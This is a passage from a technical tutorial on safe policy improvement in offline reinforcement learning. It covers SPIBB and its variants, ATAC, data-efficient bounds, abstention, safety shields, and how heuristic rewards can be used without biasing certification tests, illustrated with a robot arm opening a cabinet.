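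In practice, researchers choose much lower thresholds and check the results by experiment. Laroche and colleagues repeated each test on small tasks 100,000 times and compared methods by their average return and by the average return of their worst 1% of runs. SPIBB did better than competing methods on both measures. A variant that can also reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action was even safer in most cases, although the proof doesn't cover that variant.

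SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which are often unknown when people made the decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) proved a guarantee for a baseline estimated from the same data used to train the new policy, and found little loss of performance.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the fixed threshold with a limit on how far the policy can change, which is tighter where the model is less certain. They describe this method, Soft-SPIBB, as provably safe. Scholl and colleagues identified limitations of Soft-SPIBB in 2022 and proposed solutions, according to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026). A designer relying on the original guarantee should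 check it against the 2022 work.

### Neural policies

A camera image of the cabinet almost never repeats exactly, so counting visits to each state doesn't work. Laroche and colleagues built a neural version of SPIBB that uses pseudo-counts, which estimate how often similar states appear in the data. It trained reliably on a navigation task, but their theorem covers only tasks with finitely many states.

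*Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus) avoids counts by limiting how much each action's probability can change relative to the baseline's. In one setting, the new probability must be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the old one, so an action that the baseline takes 2% of the time can rise only to 3%. This limit suits rarely taken actions because the error in an action's estimated value shrinks with the square root of the number of times it appears in the data. The method reduces the risk of a harmful change but doesn't provide a test with error probability δ.

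Adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC) has a stronger theoretical basis. Cheng, Xie and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It trains a policy, the actor, against a second network, the critic, which estimates action values. For a critic f, the actor's score is

L(π, f) = average over logged states of [f(s, π's action) − f(s, baseline's action)]

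The actor maximises this score. The critic minimises the score plus a penalty, with weight β, for values that are inconsistent with the logged rewards and transitions. If the logs clearly show that pulling works better than twisting, the critic incurs a penalty for values that contradict this. But if the baseline never pushed, the critic can give pushing a very low value, and the actor gains nothing by trying it.

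A short argument shows why the resulting policy is at least as good as the baseline:

- If the actor copies the baseline, its score is zero for every critic. The best policy against the worst critic therefore scores at least zero.
- The policy's true action values are perfectly consistent with the task, so they incur no penalty. The critic could have chosen them, so the score under the chosen critic is no higher than the score under the true values.
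- By the performance difference lemma, the score under the true values is (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)). This must therefore be at least zero.

Because the advantages here are those of the new policy, the lemma averages over the baseline's states, which the logs contain.

The argument works for any β of zero or more, which matters because a designer can't tune β safely without running the policy. But it assumes unlimited data from the baseline, a policy network that can reproduce the baseline, a critic network that can represent the true values of every policy considered, and exact optimisation. With finite data, the learned policy can fall short of the baseline by an amount that depends on the size of the networks and the dataset. A designer can't verify these assumptions for a large network, so it is safer to use ATAC to produce a good candidate and then test it on fresh episodes.

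### Reducing the amount of data

The SPIBB bound contains the logarithm of 2^S, so the required count grows in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, derived a better bound. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, describe it as the best currently known. Part of the gain comes from rewriting each action with many possible outcomes as a series of steps with two outcomes each, so the required count grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For the earlier numerical example, we calculate these thresholds for an allowance of 0.1:

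| States | Original SPIBB bound | Wienhöft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 225 million | 5.2 million |

The improvement is large for big tasks, but millions of observations per action are still out of reach for most robots.

Engelen and colleagues reduce the data needed by using knowledge about the task. If the designer knows that the gripper slips with the same probability at every drawer position, even without knowing what that probability is, the program can pool the observations from all positions. Ten observations at each of twenty positions then count as 200 observations for every position.

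They also remove actions that can't be optimal for any values of the unknown probabilities. For example, if the arm can guarantee a return of 0.5 from some state and a twist can return at most 0.4, the program can discard the twist without any data. Either technique cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 on some of the five benchmark tasks. A more precise way of finding such actions was impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single action in a single state, and another stopped without an answer after 12 hours.

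Pooling can also spread mistakes. In three of the five tasks, some of the worst runs ended below the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling because one wrong estimate affected many states. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem in the task where Engelen and colleagues tried it. They note that every drop was within the permitted loss ζ. But ζ was about 2,895 in Taxi, a small grid world where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety.

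### Deferring to the baseline and blocking dangerous actions

A new policy is easier to certify if it changes only the decisions where the data clearly favour a change. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) train policies that can abstain under uncertainty and leave the decision to the baseline. A bonus for abstaining controls how often they do so. The procedure trains one candidate for each of k bonus values and tests the candidates in order on separate data, using the allowed error probability divided by k for each test. It deploys the first candidate whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

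This test estimates the candidate's difference from the baseline directly, unlike HCPI. If the candidate agrees with the baseline in 90% of cases, those cases contribute zero to the estimated difference and add no noise.

In simulations with δ = 0.05, the method approved a worse policy in at most 5% of runs. With 1,000 or more samples, it found improvements more often than HCPI, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method without abstention did better. The lower bound relies on a normal approximation, so the guarantee is approximate in small samples. The theory covers only single decisions between two options, so it could apply to a robot arm choosing between two grips from a photograph of the drawer, but not to the sequence of movements that follows.

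A policy can beat a dangerous baseline and still be unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add to SPIBB a shield that blocks actions that could lead to unsafe states. For every transition, they use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a range that should contain its true probability. The shield then calculates the risk of failure from the worst probabilities within these ranges and blocks an action if that risk exceeds a limit.

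Suppose 5% of recorded fast pulls hit the cabinet, and the limit is 20%. With an error probability of 0.001 for this transition, the worst-case risk is about 24% after 100 observations and 19% after 200. The shield would therefore block fast pulls after 100 observations but allow them after 200.

The shield also changes the baseline by moving the probability of blocked actions to allowed ones. The guarantee is then of improvement over this *shielded* baseline, which may have a lower task return than the original. A designer who wants to replace the original controller still has to compare the new policy directly with that controller.

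The safety guarantee holds only if the designer labels the unsafe states and knows which transitions are possible. The shield also calculates the risk of each action as if the arm would act as safely as possible afterwards, and it ignores risks already taken. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of a collision and a safe way to continue always exists. With a limit of 20%, the shield allows the action every time, but a policy that takes it ten times would have a 65% chance of a collision.

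Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four tasks and found that the shield helped most when data were scarce. In a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. These experiments used SPIBB thresholds of three to seven observations, far too few to give a meaningful theoretical guarantee of improvement.

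### Where the heuristic reward can help

The designer can freely use a heuristic reward to train policies, to decide which saved versions look promising, or to choose a candidate from HCPI's training data. If the test data are separate, the error probability is at most δ however the designer found the candidate. A misleading heuristic then wastes a test, but it doesn't raise a bad policy's chance of passing above δ.

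The test must use the task reward alone. If the baseline is the opener from the cabinet task and the candidate is the hoverer, the hoverer would pass a test on J + H after a few episodes, with a lead of about 60, but would almost certainly fail a test on J.

The heuristic shouldn't influence which test episodes count. If the designer leaves out episodes in which the hand never reached the handle, a policy that often fails to reach it could pass. With SPIBB, the designer can add a heuristic when searching for a policy, but has to calculate the predicted improvement Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_b) from the task reward.

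Correctly implemented potential-based shaping is an exception in principle, because it preserves differences in task return. But including the shaping rewards in a test with complete episodes has no advantage, because they cancel in every pair. Any mistake in the shaping code could also bias the result.

A heuristic also can't make up for logs that contain no successes. If the baseline never opened the drawer in the recorded episodes, every weighted task return is zero, so HCPI can't certify any improvement, however good the candidate is. The designer then has to collect new data, perhaps by running the candidate under supervision. A small number of paired episodes can be enough. If the candidate alone succeeds in five pairs and the baseline alone in none, the candidate passes the sign test at δ = 0.05, provided the designer fixed the number of pairs in advance.
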